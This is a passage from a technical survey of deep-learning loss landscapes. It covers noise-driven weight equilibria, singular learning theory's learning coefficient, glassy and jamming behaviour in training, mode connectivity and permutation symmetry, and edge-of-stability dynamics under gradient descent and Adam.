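A follow-up by the same group, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, let the length of the weight vector change. If the output does not depend on the length r, the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras each noisy step makes the vector longer. Weight decay makes it shorter, and the two effects balance at

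r⁴ = ησ²(P − 1)/(2κ)

where κ is the strength of the weight decay and σ² is the noise per weight at unit length. If one calls κ the pressure, r²/2 the volume and ησ²/(2r²) the temperature, this becomes the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (P − 1)/2. With isotropic noise, the direction of the weights also follows a Boltzmann distribution in the loss at that temperature.

They trained a thin ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The predicted length was accurate except when both were large. Thermodynamics also predicts how the entropy should respond to the two settings:

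∂S/∂ln η − ∂S/∂ln κ = (P − 1)/2

After smoothing the noisy entropy estimates, they found that this held to within about 3 per cent.

That accuracy is weak evidence that the loss acts as an energy. Stretching a unit sphere to radius r adds (P − 1) ln r to the entropy, and r grows as the fourth root of η/κ. Together these give the whole right-hand side, so the equation holds as long as the entropy of the weights' direction depends on η and κ only through their product. This follows from the length formula alone, because the effective learning rate η/r² depends on the same product. The theory also assumes that σ² stays the same across settings, but it varied in the networks. Because real noise is anisotropic, the group used Chaudhari and Soatto's unknown Φ as the energy instead of the loss, so they could not test whether the free energy was at its minimum.

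### Quiet gradients instead of flat valleys

Noise that follows the curvature depends on the errors being about equally large for every output. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a model in which they are not. Their starting point was an earlier result that SGD with a small learning rate behaves as if it minimised

L(w) + (η/4) × average of |mini-batch gradient|²

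Among points with the same lowest loss, stochastic gradient descent therefore favors those where the mini-batch gradients are smallest. Researchers worked out which points those are for linear networks of any depth, trained on labels so noisy that no network can fit them exactly. They measured sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

Two outputs and two layers are enough to show the effect. Suppose that the inputs are two independent numbers of variance 1, and the network must reproduce them. Path 1 multiplies the first input by 1/a and then by a, and path 2 multiplies the second by 1/b and then by b. The choice of a and b does not change the network's output. If the label noise has variance 1 on output 1 and ν on output 2, the average squared length of a single example's gradient is

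(1 + ν)(1/a² + 1/b²) + 2(a² + νb²)

With ν = 1, the smallest value is at a = b = 1, which is also the flattest solution, with a sharpness of 8. With ν = 0.0001, the smallest value is at a² = 0.71 and b² = 71, where the sharpness is about 146. A large b adds almost no gradient noise in this case because the second output's error, which b multiplies, is very small. It also shrinks the signal in the middle of path 2. That signal multiplies the errors of both outputs in the last layer's gradients, so a smaller signal makes those gradients less noisy.

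In this model, SGD reaches the flattest solution if and only if the label noise is equally strong on every output. With unequal noise, the solution can be arbitrarily sharp. Earlier proofs that label noise leads to flat minima covered networks with one output, where the noise cannot be unequal. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, nonlinear networks, including a transformer, also reached sharper solutions when the noise was more unequal. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped. They suggest that text has very unequal noise, because words such as "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

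All solutions in this model compute the same function, so the extra sharpness does not change the test error, although it lowers the largest stable learning rate. The theory covers only small learning rates. If the network fits every example, there is no gradient noise to favor one solution over another.

### Counting the volume exactly

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights are not uniquely determined, gives the correct volume for any shape of valley, including one with flat directions. It asks how fast the region with a loss less than ε above the minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero. Apart from constants and logarithms, the volume is

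V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent is the learning coefficient, usually written λ. In the rest of this section, λ means this exponent, not a curvature.

For the loss x², the region where the loss is below ε is an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. For x⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the first interval becomes 100 times narrower and the second 10 times narrower. A direction along which the loss does not change at all has λ = 0. The Hessian at the minimum is zero both for x⁴ and for this flat direction, so it does not distinguish them.

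Exponents of independent directions add up. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues explain in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that λ is half the rank of the Hessian if the loss is a sum of quadratic terms, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights. In general, half the rank is only a lower bound. The loss u²v² has a zero Hessian at the origin, where its two lines of minima cross, but λ is 1/2 there. The crossing adds a logarithmic factor to the volume of the low-loss region. In the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, u²v² is below 10⁻⁴ over an area of 0.22, while u² is below 10⁻⁴ over an area of 0.04.

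A Bayesian posterior for n examples has temperature 1/n, so it spreads over points whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy in units of the temperature:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A's, but its λ is higher by 40. At 100,000 examples, B's lower loss adds 100 to its log posterior relative to A's, and its smaller volume subtracts 460, so A is far more probable. At a million examples, the lower loss adds 1,000 and the smaller volume subtracts 553, so B is far more probable. The two are equally probable at about 530,000 examples. The posterior can therefore jump from a simple solution to a more accurate, less degenerate one as data accumulate.

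Rescaling does not affect λ, because stretching an axis multiplies the volume by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. The network with output aw has λ = 1/2 at every exact fit, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to the learning coefficient. But for the same reason, λ does not measure ordinary width. The two valleys whose volumes differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ have the same λ, and their free energies differ by a constant 69. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 6.4 in λ has the same effect.

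The theory also relates λ to generalisation. At a low temperature T, the average loss in a valley is λT above the minimum. For a quadratic, this is T/2 per curved direction. At T = 1/n the excess loss is λ/n, so a lower λ means better predictions on new data. The argument applies to weights drawn from the posterior, and SGD does not sample from it.

### Stages in small transformers

The relation between excess loss and temperature also provides a way to estimate λ. One runs Langevin dynamics around the trained weights w*, with an extra force that pulls them back towards w*, and computes

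λ ≈ (average loss of the samples − loss at w*) / T

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this throughout the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind language models. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. They marked a boundary between two stages wherever the curve of λ was briefly level.

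For the language model, they then searched for changes in its behaviour or internal structure within each stage:

| Steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token (word or part of a word) from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two attention heads begin to look back at the previous token; λ falls |
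| 8,500–17,000 | Heads form that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The regression model also had five stages. It first learned to make predictions without using the examples in its input, then learned to use them. In the third and fourth stages, λ fell and many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero, while its predictions worsened on unusually large inputs. Hessian statistics did not clearly show the stage boundaries in this model. Training runs started from different random weights had similar stages.

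The agreement is suggestive, but Hoogland and colleagues chose the stage boundaries before looking for matching changes, and they found none in the last stage of each model. They leave to future work the question of whether changes in λ cause changes in structure. Their theoretical example also accounts only for rises in λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would lower the free energy too, but the theory does not explain its timing.

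### Doubts about the estimate

Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, while most of these estimates come from the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows how much this can matter. If the loss is still sloping at w*, the samples slide downhill and their average loss can fall below the loss at w*, which makes the estimate negative. Cai trained five networks on MNIST and compared three choices for the loss to subtract:

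| Loss subtracted | After 1 pass | After 40 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the current weights | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest among the samples | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest among samples at the end of training | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

Between 40 and 100 passes, the first estimate rises and the other two fall. A researcher who used the direction of the curve to judge whether the network was becoming simpler or more complex would reach opposite conclusions depending on the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues used the loss at the current weights and report that their estimates were stable when the pull towards w* was strong enough. But Cai's calculation for a sloping loss shows that the strength of the pull also changes the estimate.

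Another method avoids the choice by using the variance of the loss among the samples, which equals λT² at low temperature. In practice each loss comes from a mini-batch, and the randomness of the batches inflates the variance. In Cai's networks this batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the total variance after 40 passes. The raw variance fell between 40 and 100 passes, but the variance left after subtracting the batch noise rose in all five networks. Cai describes this corrected variance as a measurement at a particular scale and does not equate it with λ.

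Bushnaq and colleagues raise the more basic problem that λ describes the limit of infinite data. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, the quadratic term dominates only when w is below 0.1. The exponent measured at losses well above 0.0001 is close to 1/4, and well below that it is 1/2. The exact λ is 1/2, but a network trained on finite data may never resolve the smaller scale. They propose fixing a loss scale that suits the question, but say that how to choose it is still an open problem. They also point out that if a network has not reached the best possible loss, the region of equal loss around it can contain networks that make different predictions. They would therefore measure how far a network's outputs move from those of the trained network, instead of using the training loss.

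## 2018–2024: tests for glassy behaviour and connected minima

The spin-glass model of 2015 implied that training should resemble the cooling of a glass and end above the lowest possible loss, behind barriers too high to cross. In 2018 several groups tested this on real networks. Some tracked how the weights moved during training, and others searched for paths between networks that had started from different random weights. Small networks behaved like glasses, but large ones fitted their data with no sign of crossing barriers, and low-loss curves connected their solutions.

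### What a glass does

If a liquid cools fast enough, its molecules have no time to form a crystal. They get stuck in a disordered arrangement and move towards lower energy ever more slowly. Physicists call this slowdown "ageing". The older the glass, the longer its molecules take to move a given distance. Many glasses also show "caging", in which a molecule's neighbours hold it in place for a while before it escapes.

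The standard test compares the system at two times. For a network with P weights, one waits for a time t_w, records the weights, and measures how far they have moved after a further time t:

Δ(t_w, t) = (1/P) Σᵢ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]²

In equilibrium, Δ depends only on t, so the curves for all waiting times coincide. In an ageing system, the curves for longer waiting times rise later. Caging appears as a plateau in the curve.

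A very flat minimum can cause ageing without any barriers. Under gradient flow on the loss x², the weight x takes the same time to halve at any age. On the loss x⁴, it shrinks as 1/√t, so halving it takes three times as long as training has already lasted, or 300 units of time at age 100 and 30,000 at age 10,000.

### Two-time measurements

In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues applied the test to four networks: a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 rectified units, a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network with about 60,000, and ResNet-18. They trained the networks on image data with SGD at a constant learning rate, and in most cases continued long after the networks had fitted every training example.

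Training had three stages. The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time while the weights aged. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. Dividing Δ by the strength of the gradient noise at time t_w made the curves for different waiting times coincide, as they would if the weights were moving at random along the bottom of a valley.

The spherical spin glass also ages, but its curves have a plateau, and it keeps ageing even as its energy approaches a constant value above the minimum. The networks reached almost zero loss without the exponentially long time a spin glass takes to cross its barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training slows because more and more directions become flat.

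They inferred this from the movement of the weights and did not measure curvature. Their best evidence is the network with 10,000 hidden units, which aged like the others although theory suggests that such a wide network has no barriers. The curves matched less closely for deeper residual networks, possibly because the noise changed too quickly for the correction to work.

They then cut the wide network's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network's loss levelled off well above zero, and its curves coincided at short times and showed ageing at long times, as in a glass. They conjectured from this that a sharp transition separates networks with too few weights from those with enough.

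*Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* reports a broader comparison between neural networks and structural glasses, such as window glass, using about ten thousand networks. Kerr Winter and Janssen trained networks with six hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, then continued with Langevin dynamics at a range of temperatures. They measured how long 10 per cent of the weights took to move more than a small fixed distance.

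At high temperatures, halving the temperature doubled this time, as it does for particles that wander freely. In a glass, the time would become infinite at some temperature above zero. In small networks, and in those with weight decay, it levelled off at low temperatures, where the slope of the loss moved the weights faster than the noise did. These networks aged at low temperatures, but over waiting times that differed by a factor of only 7.5. Large networks without weight decay did not age. This agrees with the last stage that Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw, since these networks had already reached almost zero loss.

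No network showed caging. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the valleys of a loss landscape have no typical size, whereas a molecule's cage is about as wide as a molecule. At low temperatures, the weights did show one glass-like feature, splitting into a fast-moving group and a slow-moving one.

### Unfitted examples as touching particles

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, explained the transition by analogy with packed particles. Soft balls in a box repel each other only when they overlap. At low density they can all fit without overlapping, so the energy is zero. Above a critical density they no longer fit and jam into a disordered solid.

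In the analogy, the weights are the positions of the balls, each training example is a pair of balls, and the number of examples per weight is the density. An unfitted example is a pair that touches. The match is closest for the quadratic hinge loss, ½ max(0, m − yf)², where y is +1 or −1, f is the network's output and m is the margin. An example stops contributing to this loss once the output has the right sign and a size of at least m, just as two balls stop interacting once they separate.

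A counting argument then limits where poor minima can exist. Suppose training stops at a positive loss with U unfitted examples.

1. Only unfitted examples contribute to the Hessian, so the Gauss–Newton part G is flat in at least P − U directions.
2. In rectified networks, about half of the eigenvalues of the residual part S are negative, so S curves downward in about P/2 directions.
3. If U is less than P/2, these two sets of directions must overlap, because their dimensions add up to more than P. The loss then curves downward along some direction, and the point is not a minimum.

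A smooth network with P weights could therefore have a poor minimum only if it failed to fit at least P/2 examples, which is impossible with more than two weights per example. The kinks in rectified units can hold the weights in place along 21 to 25 per cent of directions, which raises the limit to about four weights per example.

The argument is not a proof, because it relies on the observed symmetry of the spectrum of S and requires every weight to affect the output. It does not apply to the single rectified unit described earlier, which is off on its only example, because neither of that unit's weights affects the output there.

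Geiger and colleagues tested the prediction on random inputs with random labels, using networks with about 8,000 weights. The loss reached zero with fewer than 2.8 examples per weight but not with more than 2.9, where the number of unfitted examples jumped to about 0.75 per weight. Depth made no visible difference. The threshold is about 0.35 weights per example, so the theoretical limit of four is 11 times too high.

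Real images need fewer weights than random data. Kerr Winter and Janssen put the threshold for MNIST at about 0.18 weights per example, or 11,000 weights for 60,000 digits, compared with about 21,000 at the random-data threshold. The threshold also shifts somewhat with training time and optimiser, so it does not depend on the landscape alone.

At the threshold, the Hessian's spectrum has a peak at zero, then an empty gap, then a continuous band. As the loss approaches zero, the errors and S vanish, but the number of unfitted examples does not. With 0.75 unfitted examples per weight, a quarter of G's eigenvalues are zero. If the loss is slightly above zero, S broadens the peak at zero by an amount proportional to the square root of the loss. Geiger and colleagues found this pattern in rectified networks, although about 10 per cent of the eigenvalues were negative, perhaps because kinks stabilised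 those directions. In a tanh network, which has no kinks, only six of 2,232 eigenvalues were still negative after 100 million steps, and all six were tiny.

### Test error at the threshold

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) varied the size of a network with five hidden layers, trained on a fixed number of digits. As the network grew, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at the threshold, and then fell slowly. The peak disappeared when they used the lowest test error during training instead of the final one, so overfitting late in training caused it.

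Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, explained the slow fall. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with slightly different outputs. In wide networks these differences shrink as P^(−1/4), and the extra test error grows with their square, so it shrinks as P^(−1/2). For 10,000 digits, they fitted

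test error ≈ 0.054 + 6.4 P^(−1/2) − 49 P^(−3/4)

This gives 6.6 per cent at 100,000 weights and 5.9 per cent at a million, with a limit of 5.4 per cent. As a check, they averaged the outputs of 20 networks, which removes most of the random differences between them. The test error of the average was nearly constant beyond the threshold. They argue that the network's outputs become extremely large at the threshold, which would account for the peak.

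Flatness does not explain any of this, because with the hinge loss the Hessian is zero once every example meets its margin, whether the network is just past the peak or far beyond it.

### Curves between solutions

Two groups independently found in 2018 that solutions from separate training runs are connected. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two copies of a network from different random weights, reaching w₁ and w₂. They then looked for a curve of the form

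w(s) = (1 − s)²w₁ + 2s(1 − s)θ + s²w₂

which starts at w₁ when s = 0 and ends at w₂ when s = 1. The point θ has as many coordinates as the network has weights, and it determines how the curve bends. To find it, they repeatedly chose a random s, computed the gradient of the loss at w(s), and moved θ downhill. A pass through the data took at most about 50 per cent longer than in ordinary training.

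The table compares the two trained networks with the worst points on the straight line and on the curve. The training loss includes a penalty on large weights.

| Network and data | Training loss: ends / line / curve | Test error (%): ends / line / curve |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 / 2.57 / 0.040 | 7.0 / 90.0 / 7.0 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 / 2.61 / 0.022 | 5.7 / 80.0 / 6.2 |
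| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 / 2.20 / 0.038 | 4.6 / 66.6 / 4.8 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 / 4.94 / 0.141 | 29.9 / 99.0 / 31.2 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 / 5.53 / 0.098 | 24.4 / 98.8 / 26.1 |

Along the straight line between the two minima, VGG-16's error on CIFAR-10 rises to 90 per cent, the same as random guessing, while along the curve it never exceeds the error at the endpoints.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a method chemists developed to find the easiest route for a reaction. They placed a chain of points on the straight line between two solutions and moved each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that points could not slide along it from high loss to low loss. They kept the points evenly spaced and added new ones where the loss between neighbours was too high.

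For a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones) on CIFAR-10, the average training loss rose from 0.0008 at the solutions to 0.0046 at the highest points of the paths. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.043 to 0.298, and the test error rose from 30.3 to 32.4 per cent. Barriers were generally lower in wider and deeper networks.

Whether these count as "essentially no barriers" depends on what they are compared with. They are small next to the loss of an untrained network, which is 4.6 on CIFAR-100. But at a temperature of 0.0005, the example used earlier, even the DenseNet's rise of 0.0038 would make a crossing about 2,000 times slower. The measured barriers are upper limits, since a better search might find lower paths, but SGD would not necessarily follow those paths.

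The networks along a curve do not all compute the same function. When Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks on a path between two ResNet-164 solutions, the test error was 21.0 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for the two end networks alone and 21.0 per cent for three separately trained networks. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found low-loss regions of several dimensions that each connect many solutions.

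### Symmetry and spare units

Some valleys exist because different weights give the same function. Rescaling the weights of a rectified network traces out a continuous valley, such as the curve aw = 1 in the earlier example. Reordering the units of a layer also leaves the function unchanged but produces separate copies of a solution. A layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, possible orders.

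Huang and Deng attribute connected valleys to both symmetries. However, reordering alone does not connect anything, as a network with two rectified units shows. Let the output be

f(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁x) + v₂ max(0, u₂x)

and let the correct answer be 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. One solution is u = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1), so unit 1 handles the positive input and unit 2 the negative one. Swapping the units gives a second solution, u = (−1, 1) and v = (1, 1).

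Halfway along the straight line between them, both u's are zero, so the output is zero and the loss is ½. Every other path also crosses a barrier, because u₁ must pass through zero. At that point unit 2 alone can fit only one of the two inputs, so the loss is at least ¼.

A third unit removes the barrier. Suppose it starts with v₃ = 0, so it does not affect the output. The weights can then change as follows, with the loss at zero throughout:

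1. Set u₃ to −1, then lower v₂ to 0 while raising v₃ to 1. Unit 3 now does the work of unit 2.
2. Change u₂ from −1 to 1, which has no effect because v₂ is 0. Then lower v₁ to 0 while raising v₂ to 1.
3. Change u₁ from 1 to −1, then lower v₃ to 0 while raising v₁ to 1.

Draxler and colleagues described the same manoeuvre for a network that computes "exclusive or". In 2021, Şimşek and colleagues proved more generally that adding one unit per layer connects all the reordered copies of a minimal network's solution.

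Extra weights can also create valleys that don't come from symmetry. Fitting each example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, so fitting N examples with P weights normally leaves a surface of solutions with P − N dimensions. Cooper used related reasoning for squared loss in 2018. This counting argument does not show that the surface is connected. According to Huang and Deng, Nguyen proved that for networks with piecewise-linear units and enough weights, the set of points below any given loss is connected, so all the global minima belong to a single valley.

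### Matching the units

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barrier on the straight line between two SGD solutions arises mostly because the two networks' units are in different orders. Suitably reordering the second network's units should keep the loss low along the whole line. In the example with two units, undoing the swap makes the two solutions identical and lowers the barrier from ½ to zero. The conjecture is much stronger than this example, because separately trained networks are not exact copies of each other even after reordering.

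To reorder a layer, one multiplies its weights W and biases b by a permutation matrix Π, and undoes this in the next layer. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives the identity behind this, where z is the layer's input and σ the nonlinear function:

σ(Wz + b) = Πᵀσ(ΠWz + Πb)

Trying every order of the units is impossible, so algorithms pair up units that resemble each other, for instance by choosing the pairing that brings the two networks' weights closest together. In 2022 Ainsworth and colleagues introduced such methods under the name Git Re-Basin. According to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), they used them to connect two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 by a straight line in weight space along which the loss was nearly constant.

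Reordering hidden units cannot remove every barrier. A network with one hidden unit and output aw has nothing to reorder, yet (a, w) = (0.1, 10) and (10, 0.1) both fit a target of 1 exactly. Halfway between them, the output is 25.5 and the loss is 300. Ordinary training rarely produces such lopsided weights, as the discussion of rescaling showed.

A subtler failure occurs in a linear network with two hidden units that must copy its two inputs to its two outputs. Its examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In solution A, each unit carries one input, with weights of 1 going in and out. Solution B differs only in that unit 2 has weights of −1 on both sides. Every path between A and B reaches a loss of at least ¼, because unit 2 cannot change sign without the network losing one direction of its input. Reordering B's units makes a curved path of zero loss possible, but the loss on the straight line still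 reaches ⅛. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering is enough to connect any two exact solutions of linear networks like this one, with invertible weight matrices and at least two hidden units, though not necessarily by a straight line.

With more than two networks, the conjecture has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, each pair of networks has its own suitable reordering. In the strong version, a single reordering of each network would connect it to all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that the evidence supports only the weak version. It also reports that one reordering can align two networks throughout training and throughout repeated pruning of their weights. For three separately trained networks, barriers remained but were lower in wider networks.

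## 2018–2026: training at the edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. Textbooks therefore advised measuring or guessing the sharpness and choosing a learning rate small enough to avoid divergence. From 2018, experiments on networks showed that the learning rate also affects the sharpness, which changes during training and often ends up at the limit set by the learning rate.

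### Early signs and the catapult

Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E noticed in 2018 that full-batch gradient descent ended at solutions with a sharpness of about 2/η. Stability only requires the sharpness to be below 2/η, so it didn't explain why the sharpness ended so close to that limit. In the same year, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the sharpness during SGD rose to a peak and then fell, and that the peak was lower with larger learning rates or smaller batches. When they removed the movement along the top Hessian eigenvector from each update, the sharpness rose further than usual, so something about movement in that direction had been limiting it.

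Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) looked at networks whose sharpness is already above 2/η at the start. Some of these diverged, but others jumped to a flatter region and trained normally from there, which the group called a catapult. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Let the output be f = uv, with one example whose correct answer is 0, so the loss is ½f². Let k = u² + v², which is the sharpness when f is near zero. One step of gradient descent gives

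f ← f(1 − ηk + η²f²)

k ← k + ηf²(ηk − 4)

With η = 1, the stability limit is 2. Starting from k = 3 and f = 0.1, the steps are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output f | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.70 | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| k | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.95 | 2.79 | 2.20 | 0.71 |
| Loss | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The output flips sign and grows, as it would on a quadratic loss. But k falls by an amount proportional to f², so the growing output soon brings ηk below 2, and the loss then shrinks to zero. If ηk starts above 4, k rises instead and the weights never settle.

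### Sharpness that rises to the limit

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues showed that networks reach the stability limit even when they start far below it. In one of their main examples, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared loss. With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training but stayed below the limit of 600. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

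At a learning rate of 0.01, the same network's sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing along the top eigenvector, a little further each time. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss, and then the loss spiked. On a quadratic the loss would have kept growing, but here it came back down and kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

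They found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks with several kinds of unit, in deep linear networks, in a transformer trained on text, and in standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. The next few Hessian eigenvalues also rose until they were near 2/η. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the limit for that method. This limit is (2 + 2β)/η for ordinary momentum with fraction β, which is above 2/η. It is below 2/η for Nesterov's variant, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights.

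Staying below the limit is possible but slow. When Cohen and colleagues followed the gradient flow of a VGG network with batch normalisation, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. A learning rate that is stable throughout must therefore be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329. They also found that the traditional rule of resetting the learning rate at each step to 1 divided by the current sharpness did much worse than keeping it fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, although the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

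Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it disappears in the infinite-width limit with a fixed kernel. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training as the predictions become confident. Cohen and colleagues did not know why the sharpness rises, and there is still no general explanation.

### Adam follows a different limit

Most networks are trained with Adam or a relative of it, which divides each weight's step by p, roughly the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. It also replaces the gradient by a running average m, with m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁) × gradient. If p is held fixed, the stability limit follows from a short calculation. Take one direction with curvature λ after allowing for p. At the limit, the weight w and the average m just flip sign at every step. The flip of w requires ηm = 2w, and the flip of m requires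 (1 + β₁)m = (1 − β₁)λw. Together they give

λ = (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

For the usual β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/η. The relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after dividing each (i, j) entry by √(pᵢpⱼ).

In real Adam, p keeps changing, so the calculation may not apply. But Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022, *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*) found that the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there in full-batch training of several image networks. With seven other adaptive methods, it levelled off at each method's own limit.

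When the researchers froze p at its value from the middle of an earlier run, the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising at the edge of stability. When p could adapt, the raw sharpness usually kept rising, because p grew with it and shortened the steps. Adam can therefore enter sharp regions that gradient descent cannot. The raw sharpness rose even without mini-batch noise, so noise is not needed to explain why Adam often finds sharper solutions than SGD.

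### Why training does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained what brings the sharpness back down. A loss with two weights contains the essentials:

L = ½yx² − cy

The weight y is the curvature felt by x, and the term −cy rewards a larger y, so the loss has progressive sharpening built in. Gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x

y ← y + η(c − ½x²)

Let η = 0.01 and c = 1, so the limit is y = 200, and start at y = 200 with x = 0.1. The weights then go through a cycle:

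1. While x is small, y rises by about 0.01 a step.
2. Above y = 200, the factor 1 − ηy is below −1. At y = 201 it is −1.01, so x flips sign and grows by 1 per cent a step.
3. After about 230 steps, y is near 202 and x² passes 2. Now ½x² is larger than c, so y starts to fall.
4. x keeps growing until y is back at 200, which takes another 70 steps or so. By then x is nearly 4 and y is falling six times as fast as it first rose.
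5. y drops to about 198, and x shrinks until y can rise again. The whole cycle takes about 600 steps.

Over a cycle, y returns to about where it began, so its changes add up to about zero. The average of ½x² must then be about c, and the average of x² about 2c.

A general loss works the same way. If the weights are a distance x from the valley floor along the top eigenvector, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇λ₁, where λ₁ is the sharpness. This term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It makes each gradient descent step also move the weights towards lower sharpness, by a distance proportional to x². A quadratic loss has no third derivatives, so nothing stops the weights from diverging.

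Damian and colleagues concluded that gradient descent at the edge approximately minimises the loss subject to the sharpness staying at or below 2/η. The loss keeps falling in the long run because movement continues in the other directions. Their equations predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path in tests on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. In these networks, the cycles died out after a few rounds and the swing settled at a steady size.

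Their proof assumes progressive sharpening and covers a limited number of steps with a single eigenvalue at the edge. In the experiments, they stopped training when the second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η. With more eigenvalues at the edge, the movement became much more chaotic. They had to extend the equations for cross-entropy, where the loss along the top eigenvector is not close to a parabola and the sharpness can settle somewhat above or below 2/η. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

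Self-stabilisation may also explain why practitioners raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, as Goyal and colleagues did with large batches. If the rate rises slowly, the sharpness never exceeds the limit by much, and the swings can reduce it before the weights diverge.

### Averaging out the swings

Following several interacting swings in detail is hard. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, argued that it is also unnecessary, since what matters over thousands of steps is the average path. The swing x averages to zero, so the term in the gradient that is proportional to x drops out. The term with x² remains, and the average path follows

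dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇λ₁]

where σ² is the average of x². This is the central flow. To find σ², they required that the sharpness stay at 2/η, which leaves only one possible value:

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇λ₁) / |∇λ₁|²

In the toy loss, ∇λ₁ points along y with length 1 and the slope of the loss along y is −c, so σ² = 2c, as before. Substituting σ² into the flow removes exactly the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. It is ordinary gradient flow inside the region, and it moves along the boundary when it reaches it.

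The loss along the central flow never rises. The measured training loss is higher by σ²/η because the weights oscillate across the valley while their average stays near the floor. The central flow therefore separates the slow decrease in loss from the extra loss caused by oscillation, two effects that are mixed together in a jagged loss curve.

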